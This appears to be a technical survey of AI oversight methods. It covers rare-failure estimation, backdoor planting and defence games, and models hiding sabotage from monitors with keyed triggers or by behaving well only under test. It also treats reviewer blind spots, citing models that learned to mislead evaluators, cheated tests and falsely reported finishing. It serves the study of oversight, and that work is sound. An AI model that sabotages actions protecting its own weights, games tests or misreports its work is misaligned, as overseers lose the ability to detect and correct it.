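Low-probability estimation aims to calculate the chance of a failure too rare to appear in any affordable sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem using a distribution of inputs, a model M and a checker C that returns 1 if an output is a failure. The task is to estimate

Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ]

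for a random input x. If the true probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain no failures. Sampling then can't tell a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰ from 1 in 10²⁰.

ARC's hypothetical heuristic estimator would instead work out the probability from the model's internal calculations. The idea grew out of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which estimates the chance of two events both happening by multiplying their separate chances when nothing is known about how they are related. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so the first guess for the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is 1/(ln N)². The same reasoning gives the same first guess for x and x + 1, but that guess can be revised because one of those numbers is always even, so they are never both prime after 2 and 3.

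Suppose that a model fails only when three internal conditions occur together, and each occurs on 1 in 1,000 inputs. An overseer can measure each rate with a modest sample and multiply the three rates to get one in a billion. This estimate is far too low if the conditions tend to occur together.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested such methods on small language models with one, two or four layers, estimating how often each model would output a particular word or word fragment. They measured the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running about 4 billion random inputs. Methods that searched for inputs producing the output often found none, and so gave an estimate of zero. An earlier method by Wu and Hilton splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines the parts from different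 inputs as if they were independent. It avoided estimates of zero but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

Parulekar and Liu instead move through the space of possible activations in stages, much as Eshra and colleagues do with prompts. Their estimates were less biased overall but varied more from one output to another. Which method is better depends on how harmful a mistake would be, and an overseer who fears missing a catastrophe may prefer the method that overestimates. Neither method gives a guarantee, because the activations it finds may not correspond to any real text. The inputs were also random strings, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to large models.

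ARC has since avoided sampling altogether in a simpler setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies basic neural networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Its algorithm starts with the known input distribution and approximates how each layer changes it, tracking averages, correlations and some higher-order statistics through to the output.

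For networks with four hidden layers, the algorithm used about as much compute as running 5,695 samples. With that much compute, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that threshold, or about 1 in 570,000, and it outperformed the other methods tested until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than the threshold. Its advantage shrank in deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

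If this worked for real AI systems, developers could train a model to reduce its estimated chance of catastrophe without ever observing one. That would help with the groups for which multicalibration has too little data. But the algorithm is reliable only for random networks, and training gives a network structure that random ones lack. One ARC researcher describes a plan to record this structure as it forms and use it to improve the estimates. He says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such structure and has spent very little time on realistic inputs. UK AISI lists rare-probability estimation as an open problem and would welcome even an algorithm too slow to use in practice.

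In *Low Probability Estimation*, a former ARC researcher doubts that the method will ever give useful estimates for deployment. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. How often these properties coincide depends on what people write, and the model's weights may hold no information about that. ARC replies that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's knowledge, but the researcher spent a year at ARC without finding a clear meaning for this.

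The critic's other objection is that a model could misbehave only after it sees a particular signal. In Christiano's example, the model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, which nobody can yet find. Any test distribution that people could write today would give those factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the risk on that distribution would therefore be close to zero, and training to reduce it would probably not stop the model from misbehaving when the factors appear.

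## Can failures be hidden from every test the overseer can run?

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability protect only sets that some test in the class can recognise. A model that can recognise other sets may therefore be able to make its failures look like random mistakes.

The argument that this is possible has three premises:

1. The model can compute some property of a case that no test in the class can compute.
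2. The model can make its behaviour depend on this property, for instance by failing exactly when the property holds.
3. The property looks random to the tests. In every group that they can pick out, it holds for about the same fraction of cases.

If all three are true, a monitor that gives every action the same probability of failure, ε, passes every test, even though a fixed rule determines which actions fail.

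A property can be hard to compute and still be partly predictable. Suppose a model fails on changes that grant rights to outside accounts, and most of these happen at night. A test that can't recognise outside accounts can still find that the model fails unusually often on night-time changes. Cryptography offers properties with no such pattern that an efficient test could detect. A keyed pseudorandom function combines an input with a secret key and returns bits that no efficient program without the key can tell from coin flips. Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

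### What the tests still protect

Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, each with a ticket number. The agent puts each number through a keyed function with 1,000 possible results and sabotages the action if the result is zero. About 1,000 actions fail, and the failures look random.

Of the million actions, 10,000 change access rights, and the test class can recognise them. Only about ten of these fail. With a tolerance of δ = 0.0001, the earlier bound of εh + δ allows at most 110 failures among the 10,000, whatever the trigger is.

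Now suppose that another 1,000 actions, scattered across all kinds of work, affect the protection of the model's own weights. Recognising them requires tracing a long chain of references, which the model can do and the tests can't. If the tests can't distinguish these actions from a random sample, the model can sabotage all of them. The error rate is still 0.1% overall and in every group that the tests can identify, but it is 100% on these 1,000 actions.

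The overseer can limit these failures without recognising the dangerous actions exactly. If all 1,000 dangerous actions were access changes, the limit of 110 failures among access changes would cover them too. If the smallest recognisable group containing them had 100,000 actions, the limit would be 200. If the only such group were all actions, the limit would be 1,100, which gives no protection because it exceeds the number of dangerous actions. A crude rule that catches every dangerous action along with many harmless ones can therefore be more useful than a precise rule that misses some.

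These limits assume that triggers keep appearing at the same rate. An insider who knows the key could wait until testing ends and then give every access change a ticket number that sets off the sabotage.

### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger and normally on almost everything else. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that the company can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure can find by querying the model. Anyone with the secret key can then alter an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, and have it approved. For some simple training methods, the backdoor stays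 undetectable even if the bank can inspect the weights and the training data.

An overseer therefore has no general way to certify that a model from an untrusted source is free of backdoors. But ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that it may be enough to check whether each input is a trigger when it arrives.

### Catching a trigger as it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game. It uses a class F of functions that answer yes or no:

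1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must say which. The defender can read the whole function and see its answers on more random inputs.

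F is ε-defendable with a given confidence if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The order of moves matters. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick two functions that differ only on that input, and the defender couldn't tell which was the original. An attacker who saw the trigger before choosing f could remove a backdoor instead of adding one. For example, if every function in F returns yes on exactly one input, the attacker could choose an f that returns yes only on the trigger and an f* that returns yes only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one yes in a random place and an unrelated input that gets a no, and could only guess.

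If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on d, the VC dimension of F. The best possible confidence is 100% minus an amount proportional to dε, with a floor of 50%, which is what guessing gives. To achieve this, the defender trains a new function on a random sample of inputs labelled by the suspect function, then uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer.

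The samples have to be small enough that most contain no input where f and f* differ. With about 1/(5ε) inputs each, at least four in five samples should meet this condition, so most of the new functions are learned only from answers that f would also have given. If d = 100 and ε is one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the defender wins at least 99.85% of the time. ARC notes that for a neural network, d is similar to the number of parameters. A network with a billion parameters is therefore defendable only if the trigger is much rarer than one input in a billion. ARC considers such rarity a reasonable assumption, because training would probably remove bad behaviour that appeared more often.

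### How defence relates to learning

That method relies on an ideal learner that takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method works whenever ε is below some polynomially small threshold. They compare this with the standard definition of efficient learning, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. PAC learnability requires a fast algorithm that learns any function in the class from random examples, with high probability and few errors, whatever the distribution of inputs.

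Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the fast learner in the same voting method. The reverse is false, at least if programs can consult a shared source of random answers. The proof uses a class of functions that all look random. No fast algorithm can learn them, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f. In an extended version, the attacker can change one answer, but the defender can tell from the function's description that this input is a special case.

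Christiano and colleagues conjecture that the shared random source is unnecessary. If one-way functions exist, they expect some class of efficiently computable functions to be efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They also want a natural example of such a class, and UK AISI lists finding one as a central challenge. One candidate is small, shallow circuits of logic gates.

Decision trees show how defence can work without learning. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that leads to an answer, called a leaf. Suppose every tree has at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and f* differs from f on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The trigger's paths through the two trees must then include at least 60 questions in total, because with fewer the trees would also disagree on too many similar inputs. But a random input has only about a one in a million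 chance of needing 30 or more questions in f. The defender can therefore run the suspect tree once, count the questions on the input's path, and raise an alarm if there are at least 30.

For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions exist and programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs with identical behaviour. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a program's answer on a single input, the trigger, and an efficient defender who has both the trigger and the full program can detect the change only negligibly better than by guessing. Circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient method can protect every possible network either. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but researchers still find most trained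 networks very hard to interpret.

ARC designed the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. The main flaw in the analogy is that the game's trigger is random, while a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its reasoning about whether it is still in training. The voting method may also fail because it trains new models, and whatever made the first model deceptive could affect those too.

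### Triggers learned from data

Attackers often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples of the trigger and the desired response. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning can't install a trigger that is easy for the attacker to use but infeasible for a defender to learn. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, the defender can run the same training on as many labelled examples and get the same ability.

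Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the trigger was a large number at one secret position. After training on 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models recognised it in new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger instead depended on a sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

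This weakens the argument for hidden failures. If a model learned its trigger from labels, a test class that includes models of the same size can recognise the trigger too. But the auditor needs labelled examples to find the right test, and there may be none if the trigger is rare. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear. The defender used an existing search method to find likely triggers and labelled them by watching the backdoored model. This worked for sets of up to eight strings, but with ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, or a model that develops its own trigger without training examples that label it.

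### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that replace a suspect model's predictions with clean ones without first detecting a backdoor, much as washing one's hands removes germs without detecting them. The paper calls such a method secure if its output is essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small sample. The methods also assume that the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern.

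Suppose the correct answer is a nearly linear function of the input. To get a clean prediction for an input x*, the defender picks two random inputs on a line through x*, chosen so that each alone looks like an ordinary random input. The defender queries the model on both and extends the line through its two answers back to x*. If the model answers 12 at a distance of 1 from x* and 16 at a distance of 3, the clean prediction is 10, regardless of what the model would have answered at x*. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, at most 2% of these pairs include a wrong answer, so the median of many such predictions is reliable.

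The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features, n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n labelled cases. But small errors can grow by a factor of 20n. With 50 features, the model's usual answers must be accurate to within 0.001 to guarantee a prediction accurate to within 1. For a degree-three polynomial with the same number of features, the factor is about 90 million, ignoring constants.

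This attacker resembles one who causes targeted failures because it can choose the exact case to corrupt, whereas the trigger in Christiano and colleagues' game is chosen at random. But the assumption about correct answers is hard to justify in AI oversight. For example, nobody knows a simple formula for whether a code change is safe. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers have no structure, cleaning a model by querying it takes about as much data as training a new one.

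### When the model recognises a test

A model that behaves well only during testing breaks the guarantees even if the class of tests is unlimited. Suppose all 500 high-stakes actions succeed during testing, and the monitor assigns each a zero risk of failure. The monitor's predictions are then correct on every subset of these test cases, so no auditor can find an error, but the model could still fail on all 500 in deployment.

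Such a switch changes each case's chance of failure, which a change in the mix of cases does not. The overseer could treat the cue that reveals a test as part of the case, but then the deployment cases never occurred in testing, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. A clean result like this is evidence about deployment only if the models would behave the same way there.

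Realistic tests can limit how much more often a model deliberately fails in deployment than in testing. Suppose that any check the model can run labels real cases "real" at most 5 percentage points more often than it labels tests "real". The model's decision whether to sabotage an action is one such check, with sabotage counted as the label "real", so deliberate failures can be at most 5 percentage points more common in deployment. If they occur in 0.1% of tests, they occur in at most 5.1% of real cases. This is outcome indistinguishability with the model as the distinguisher. To get the same protection for high-stakes actions, the overseer needs tests of those actions that are equally hard to tell from real cases.

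Online guarantees allow the chance of failure to change at any time, so they still hold after the model switches its behaviour. But a long record of good behaviour can slow the learner's response. In the earlier sleeping-experts example, the learner approved about 1.5 bad access changes on average. If it first sees 20 harmless changes during testing, the "block" expert loses so much weight that the learner then approves about 32 bad ones. Restarting the learner at deployment brings the number back to 1.5. When the time of the switch is unknown, adaptive regret guarantees cover it.

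Even then, the first few failures may be unacceptable. UK AISI asks whether online methods could learn from candidate actions before the system carries them out. The overseer would need to recognise a bad action in advance, but could then learn from it without the harm occurring.

### Looking inside the model

If a trigger determines when a model fails, the model must compute something about that trigger internally. A test that reads the model's activations might therefore detect triggered cases that it couldn't detect from the input alone. In the ticket-number example, a test might pick out all 1,000 sabotaged actions by reading just one internal value, without the key. Such a test needs access to the monitored model, whereas the levels of access in outcome indistinguishability refer to access to the monitor.

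Such access doesn't always enlarge the test class enough. The impossibility result for circuits holds even when the defender has the whole program. Looking for unusual internal activity can also fail. In an example by Thomas Read in Christiano and colleagues' paper, two formulas disagree on only one of 2ⁿ possible inputs, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a detector that checks each gate for rare combinations would find nothing wrong, even on the trigger.

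These obstacles may be smaller in networks trained in the ordinary way. UK AISI notes that most encryption needs large circuits, and asks whether backdoors would be easier to detect in a model that works like a small circuit connecting simpler parts. The overseer may also have records of training. In the construction for circuits, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger, and ARC suggests that observing training might help in a similar way.

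### Eliciting bad contexts

The overseer could also search for the trigger directly. *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) considers a model that behaves well in one context but in some sense has information about a related context where it would insert a backdoor into code or lie. The problem is to find that second context. This may be easier than extracting all the information the model has, because the overseer can check a proposed context by running the model on it and looking at the output.

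A solution would supply the labelled failures that auditors lack and make tests more like deployment. It could reveal inputs that make an AI monitor ignore another AI's attack, or counterarguments that both sides of a debate have learned to avoid. If the search takes a lot of compute, the overseer could run it occasionally and train a classifier that needs less compute on the results.

Irving, Bloom and Korbak reported in 2025 that no method worked yet. One difficulty is that a model may recognise a bad context that it cannot construct, as in the earlier example of a model that waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048. They think solving only the other cases would still remove much of the risk.

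Finding an input that makes a model misbehave doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, because the input may be a jailbreak, meaning one designed to bypass the model's safety training. A commenter on the post by Irving, Bloom and Korbak argues that enough optimisation can make any language model say almost anything. By the commenter's figures, someone who controls the numbers representing a single position in the input can dictate about 124 tokens (words or word fragments) of output half the time. The three agree that this is a problem, but think it still makes sense to ask whether a model would misbehave on inputs that nobody designed to make it misbehave. They don't have a precise definition of such inputs.

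Search methods that produce natural text would help, because fluent text is more likely than gibberish to occur in real use. *ContextBench*, a benchmark for methods that modify a context to bring out a chosen behaviour, scores both how strongly the behaviour appears and how fluent the text is. Existing methods had trouble achieving both. A method that edits prompts one token at a time balanced the two better when assisted by a language model or by a model that fills in gaps in text.

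## What if the overseer's own labels are wrong?

Multicalibration compares predictions with recorded outcomes, which in AI oversight often come from reviewers who can make mistakes. If reviewers mark a failure as a success, a multicalibrated monitor learns to predict success.

In the earlier example of 100,000 code changes, 600 of the 2,000 access changes are bad, as are 400 of the other changes. If reviewers recognise only 6 of those 600 but catch 360 of the 400, the recorded failure rates are 0.3% for access changes and 0.37% for the rest. A perfectly multicalibrated monitor predicts these rates, so it rates access changes, the most dangerous group, as slightly safer than the rest. An overseer who inspects only changes with a predicted risk of 1% or more would inspect none of the 100,000 changes.

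The correction algorithm can make an accurate monitor worse. If the monitor starts with the correct 30% risk for access changes, the auditor finds it 29.7 percentage points above the recorded rate and lowers it to 0.3%. This correction reduces the squared error measured against the records, but increases the squared error measured against the truth by 0.02 × 0.297² ≈ 0.0018.

Let z be the recorded label and y the true outcome. For any group S,

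E[1[x in S] · (p(x) − y)] = E[1[x in S] · (p(x) − z)] + E[1[x in S] · (z − y)]

Multicalibration limits the first term on the right to α, but it doesn't limit the second, the label error. If a fraction η of all labels are wrong, the monitor's average prediction within S can be off by up to (α + η)/μ(S). In the example, reviewers mislabel 594 + 40 = 634 changes, so η is 0.63%. Even with α = 0, the bound for access changes is about 32 percentage points, close to the actual error of 29.7. Labels that are more than 99% accurate overall can therefore be almost useless for a group with a mass of 2%.

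Random mistakes do less harm. If reviewers flipped 20% of all labels at random, the recorded failure rates would be 38% for access changes and about 20% for the rest. Both rates would be wrong, but access changes would still stand out. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which learn to imitate human ratings, tolerate random flips in up to 30–40% of labels. It warns that such tests may understate the harm from real errors, which are not random.

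More data does not remove a systematic error, and neither does a majority vote if most reviewers make the same mistake. Hanada and Futami (2026) tested this in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, using photographs that three people had each classified. They adjusted an image classifier's probabilities to match the average human answer on whether a photograph showed an animal or a vehicle. The calibration error fell from 2.8 to 0.45 percentage points when measured against those answers, but rose against the dataset's reference labels.

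### Why failures gather where reviewers miss them

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval makes this kind of error likely, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. People misjudge some tasks in consistent ways, and training rewards whatever they approve, so it reduces the mistakes they notice but not the ones they miss.

For example, suppose an AI makes 1,000 mistakes, 500 of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 500 of a kind they catch 10% of the time. Each round of training removes the mistakes they catch. After two rounds, 5 mistakes of the first kind and 405 of the second remain. The true number of mistakes has fallen by 59%, but the number that reviewers catch has fallen by 91%, from 500 to 45. They now miss almost nine in ten of the remaining mistakes.

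The first premise is that human judgement has consistent blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues point to the history of science, where whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or pursued bad ones. For instance, many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gives more direct evidence. Its evaluators tended to trust fluent, well-structured AI answers and struggled to detect logical contradictions and subtle biases. They often skimmed or matched keywords instead of checking the reasoning.

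The second premise is that training exploits these blind spots. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy, but the evaluators approved 65.1% of its wrong answers after the training, up from 41.0% before.

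A second experiment shows how this can happen. In a pilot study, the evaluators, ten students with programming experience, wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators devised, and the share of wrong programs that the evaluators approved rose by 18.3 percentage points.

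In the first experiment, evaluators rejected 59% of the wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. A monitor that used their labels would therefore record a failure rate about 40% lower on these questions, even though every answer was still wrong. But the models were small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. Careful experts might do better, especially on cases they know to be dangerous.

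Newer models also make mistakes that look like success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' evaluations on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as tasks become harder to check.

The third premise is that later experience will not correct the records in time. In most fields, a failed experiment or a broken product eventually exposes a wrong conclusion. In AI alignment, an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. This premise is most plausible for failures whose effects are hidden or delayed. If a bad access change causes a visible outage the next day, the overseer can correct the label.

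Adding an AI reviewer may not help if it has similar blind spots. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared two judges on responses by the small model Qwen3-8B, in cases where the version written with user feedback should have won. The more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that version 80.8% of the time, but Qwen3-8B, judging its own work, chose it only 67.6% of the time. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that AI judges also miss defects when they aren't shown the evidence, and recommends checking automated repairs with something outside the loop between judge and model.

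The argument implies that a low recorded failure rate is weak evidence of safety wherever reviewers may have a blind spot. The surviving mistakes may still be few and minor. If people are best at catching the worst mistakes, as Buhl and colleagues conjectured, most of the remaining ones will be minor.

### Letting a debater overwrite human answers

Debate between AI systems has the same weakness, because a human answers the last question. Even the repeated debates of Li and colleagues do not help if the human accepts the false subclaim every time.

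Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a protocol that allows for such errors without knowing where they are. It assumes that humans are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Alice, one of the debaters, defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it, with these additional rules:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions. It may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
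2. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.
3. On all other questions, the human's answer stands.

When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives every change Bob is allowed to make.

The rule protects against the humans' mistakes because it lets Bob correct them. Suppose Alice's claim is false but the humans' mistakes make it look true. By assumption, those mistakes cover at most a fraction ε of questions, so Bob can mark exactly those questions and replace the wrong answers with right ones. Alice's argument then fails if it would have failed with correct answers. Bob can also use the rule dishonestly against a true claim, so Alice's argument needs some redundancy.

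Suppose μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. Alice argues that most of 300 pieces of evidence support her claim, and humans agree that 200 of them do. Bob can remove her majority by overwriting 50 of those answers. If she has 900 pieces of evidence and humans agree that 600 support her claim, he would have to overwrite 150, which is more than he can.

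A rule that covers every possible question is too large for Bob to write down. Irving therefore suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Each time a question comes up, Cliff decides whether to reject the human's answer and is then reset so that he cannot adapt his rule. Testing him on random questions from μ shows whether he rejects too often, and this requires no human answers. However, Cliff has to work out a good strategy before he knows where the debate will go. Irving suggests building Cliff's rule gradually instead, but does not know how to divide the allowance when the same questions can come up in different branches of an argument.

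### Limited debaters and unusual questions

Irving notes that because real debaters have limited computing power, the protocol can protect only against sets of errors that they can describe efficiently. If humans are wrong on a set of questions that Bob cannot recognise, he cannot mark them. Multicalibration has a similar limit, since it protects only groups in the test class. Irving suspects that some meaningful guarantee remains, but he is not confident.

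Choosing μ is also difficult. It could be either the natural distribution of questions people face or the distribution that trained debaters produce. These can be very different, because debaters may learn to steer towards strange questions that people answer badly.

Suppose humans are wrong on 0.1% of natural questions, but debates reach those questions 900 times as often. The humans would then be wrong on 90% of the questions they receive. Bob's allowance would cover all of these errors, since they affect only 0.1% of natural questions. But the same allowance would let him overwrite 90% of the answers in an honest debate, so few true claims would survive.

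Measuring errors on the debaters' own questions avoids this mismatch. The overseer can observe those questions but may not know the natural distribution. However, the overseer must then assume that humans are almost always right on questions that AI systems selected during training, which is much less plausible than assuming the same for ordinary questions.

The proofs by Chen and colleagues require a conclusion that still holds when a small fraction of the answers are wrong, counted over the questions asked in a particular computation. They argue that this requirement is natural because human judgement is already unreliable, and suggest rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. Both methods help with scattered mistakes, but neither corrects a mistake that most people share.

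### Objections to the protocol

Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asks how anyone could check ε. For many important questions, there is no known correct answer to compare with the human one.

One of the two partial solutions Irving offers applies when a larger team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers. The overseer can then use those answers to estimate ε if μ is known. Even then, showing with 95% confidence that humans are wrong on fewer than 0.1% of questions would take about 3,000 careful reviews that found no mistakes. The estimate would also be too low if the experts shared the original reviewers' blind spots.

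Irving also suggests raising ε until the AI system stops making useful progress, then lowering it a little. He admits that this "isn't amazing". It gives the overseer about as much protection as possible while still allowing useful progress, but that may not be enough for the true human error rate.

Dai's second objection uses an analogy with the halting problem, which is to decide whether a computer program will eventually stop. No algorithm can solve it for every program. Suppose a perfect source of answers to such questions replaces the human, and the debate is about one particular program. Bob can mark every question relevant to that program, because these are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Alice then loses even when she is right, unless she can prove her answer without help.

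Irving's reply does not address this objection, which matters for oversight because a small share of all questions can include every question on a narrow topic. If μ covers a million questions and ε is 0.1%, Bob can overwrite 1,000 answers, perhaps everything humans know about one company's access system. The protocol would then reject true claims about that system along with false ones. An overseer could set a separate ε for each topic, but would have to assume that humans are mostly right within every topic, which is false if they have a blind spot.

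Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objects that human errors have much more structure than a single number can describe. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their errors in a particular direction. He wants AI systems to study these patterns and correct for them, although the systems would already have to be aligned well enough to do this honestly. Irving's post leaves room for such corrections, since he reserves the ε-fraction for errors in unknown places and hopes that other methods can handle the known ones.

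### Correcting labels with several reviewers

Statistical methods can correct wrong labels if the overseer knows something about how they go wrong. Hanada and Futami assume that each reviewer has two fixed error rates. Let a be the chance that the reviewer flags a good action and b the chance that the reviewer flags a bad one. They replace each label z with

(z − a)/(b − a)

The average of the corrected labels equals the true failure rate. For example, if a reviewer flags 2% of good actions and 50% of bad ones, then a group in which 16.4% of actions are flagged has a true failure rate of (0.164 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02) = 30%.

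The overseer doesn't need to know the reviewers' error rates in advance if at least three reviewers label each action, because it can work out the rates from the pattern of agreement between them. Two reviewers can be enough if the overseer also splits the actions into groups with high and low predictions and the two groups have different failure rates. In tests on mortgage data with simulated reviewers, recalibrating to the raw labels raised the average calibration error from 6.4 to 11.4 percentage points, while recalibrating to corrected labels lowered it to 0.8.

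These corrections assume that reviewers err independently once the true outcome and the monitor's score are known, and that a reviewer's error rates do not depend on the score. Blind spots can violate both assumptions. If three reviewers all miss the same 594 bad access changes and flag the same six, they agree perfectly on that group, so the method estimates their error rates there as zero.

Correcting for the average error rate does not solve the problem either. In the code-change example, reviewers catch 366 of the 1,000 bad changes. Dividing the recorded rate for access changes by 0.366 raises it from 0.3% to only 0.8%, far below the true rate of 30%. If the overseer knew that reviewers catch just 1% of bad access changes, the correction would give the right answer on average. But each flagged change would then represent 100 failures, so chance variation in the six flags would move the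 estimate by about 12 percentage points either way.

*LWCal* (2026) instead gives less weight to labels that contradict the original model's predictions. This improved calibration on nine tabular tasks with moderate label noise. But if the monitor has learned its reviewers' blind spot, the labels that contradict its predictions are the six correct flags, and the method would give them less weight.

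### Multicalibration from indirect labels

An overseer may have indirect information about failures instead of a correct label for each action. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to estimate and reduce multicalibration error with such data. In one setting, the overseer has a sample of confirmed failures and a separate sample of unlabelled actions. If π is the overall failure rate, then

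E[1[x in S] · (y − p(x))] = π · Pr[x in S | failure] − E[1[x in S] · p(x)]

We can calculate the first term on the right from just π and the confirmed failures, and the second from just the unlabelled actions. Suppose π is 1% and 60% of confirmed failures are access changes. Then bad access changes must make up 0.6% of all changes, but the misled monitor predicts only 0.02 × 0.003 = 0.006%. Comparing these two figures reveals the error without requiring a label for every change.

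For this method to work, the overseer must know π, and its confirmed failures must be a random sample of all failures. If it uses the 366 failures that reviewers caught, only six (1.6%) are access changes, and the estimated failure rate for access changes is 0.8%, the same wrong answer as before. Failures discovered through later incidents may be more informative, but they over-represent the kinds that cause visible damage.

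An overseer can also do without individual labels if it knows the failure rates of two batches of changes. Suppose the rates are 1% and 5%, and access changes make up 2% of the first batch and 4.34% of the second. If the mix of failures is the same in both batches, and so is the mix of successes, solving two equations with two unknowns gives the share of failures that are access changes, about 60%. An agent that changes how it fails between batches violates this assumption.

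A third setting uses only confirmed failures, each labelled with the probability that an action like it would fail. The failures must include every kind of action, and the probabilities must be accurate. On four real datasets, Futami and Ishida's estimates in the first two settings were mostly close to those from true labels. Their estimates in the third were less reliable, probably because another model had estimated the probabilities. Futami and Ishida created the indirect labels from known true ones, so these tests do not show how the methods handle reviewers with unknown blind spots.

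### When group membership is uncertain

The overseer may also have correct outcomes but be unable to tell which actions belong to a dangerous group. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, study this problem for attributes such as race and sex, which are often missing from medical and financial data. They use a proxy, a rule that predicts membership from the available features, and prove that

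error on the true group ≤ error on the proxy group + min(e, √(e · MSE))

Here e is the fraction of all cases that the proxy misclassifies, and MSE is the predictor's mean squared error. Both group errors are weighted by the group's mass. The bound includes e because the true group and the proxy group differ only on the misclassified cases, and each prediction can be off by at most 1.

Multicalibrating on the proxy groups can reduce the bound. The bound fell from 0.42 to 0.13 for a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with proxies that predicted race and sex from the images.

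The bound is weak for rare groups. Suppose 0.6% of code changes grant rights to an outside account, and a proxy for that group misclassifies 0.1% of all changes. If the monitor's weighted error on the proxy group is 0.0002 and its squared error is 0.008, the bound on its weighted error for the true group is 0.0012. Dividing that by 0.006, the true group's share of all changes, gives a possible error of 20 percentage points within the group.

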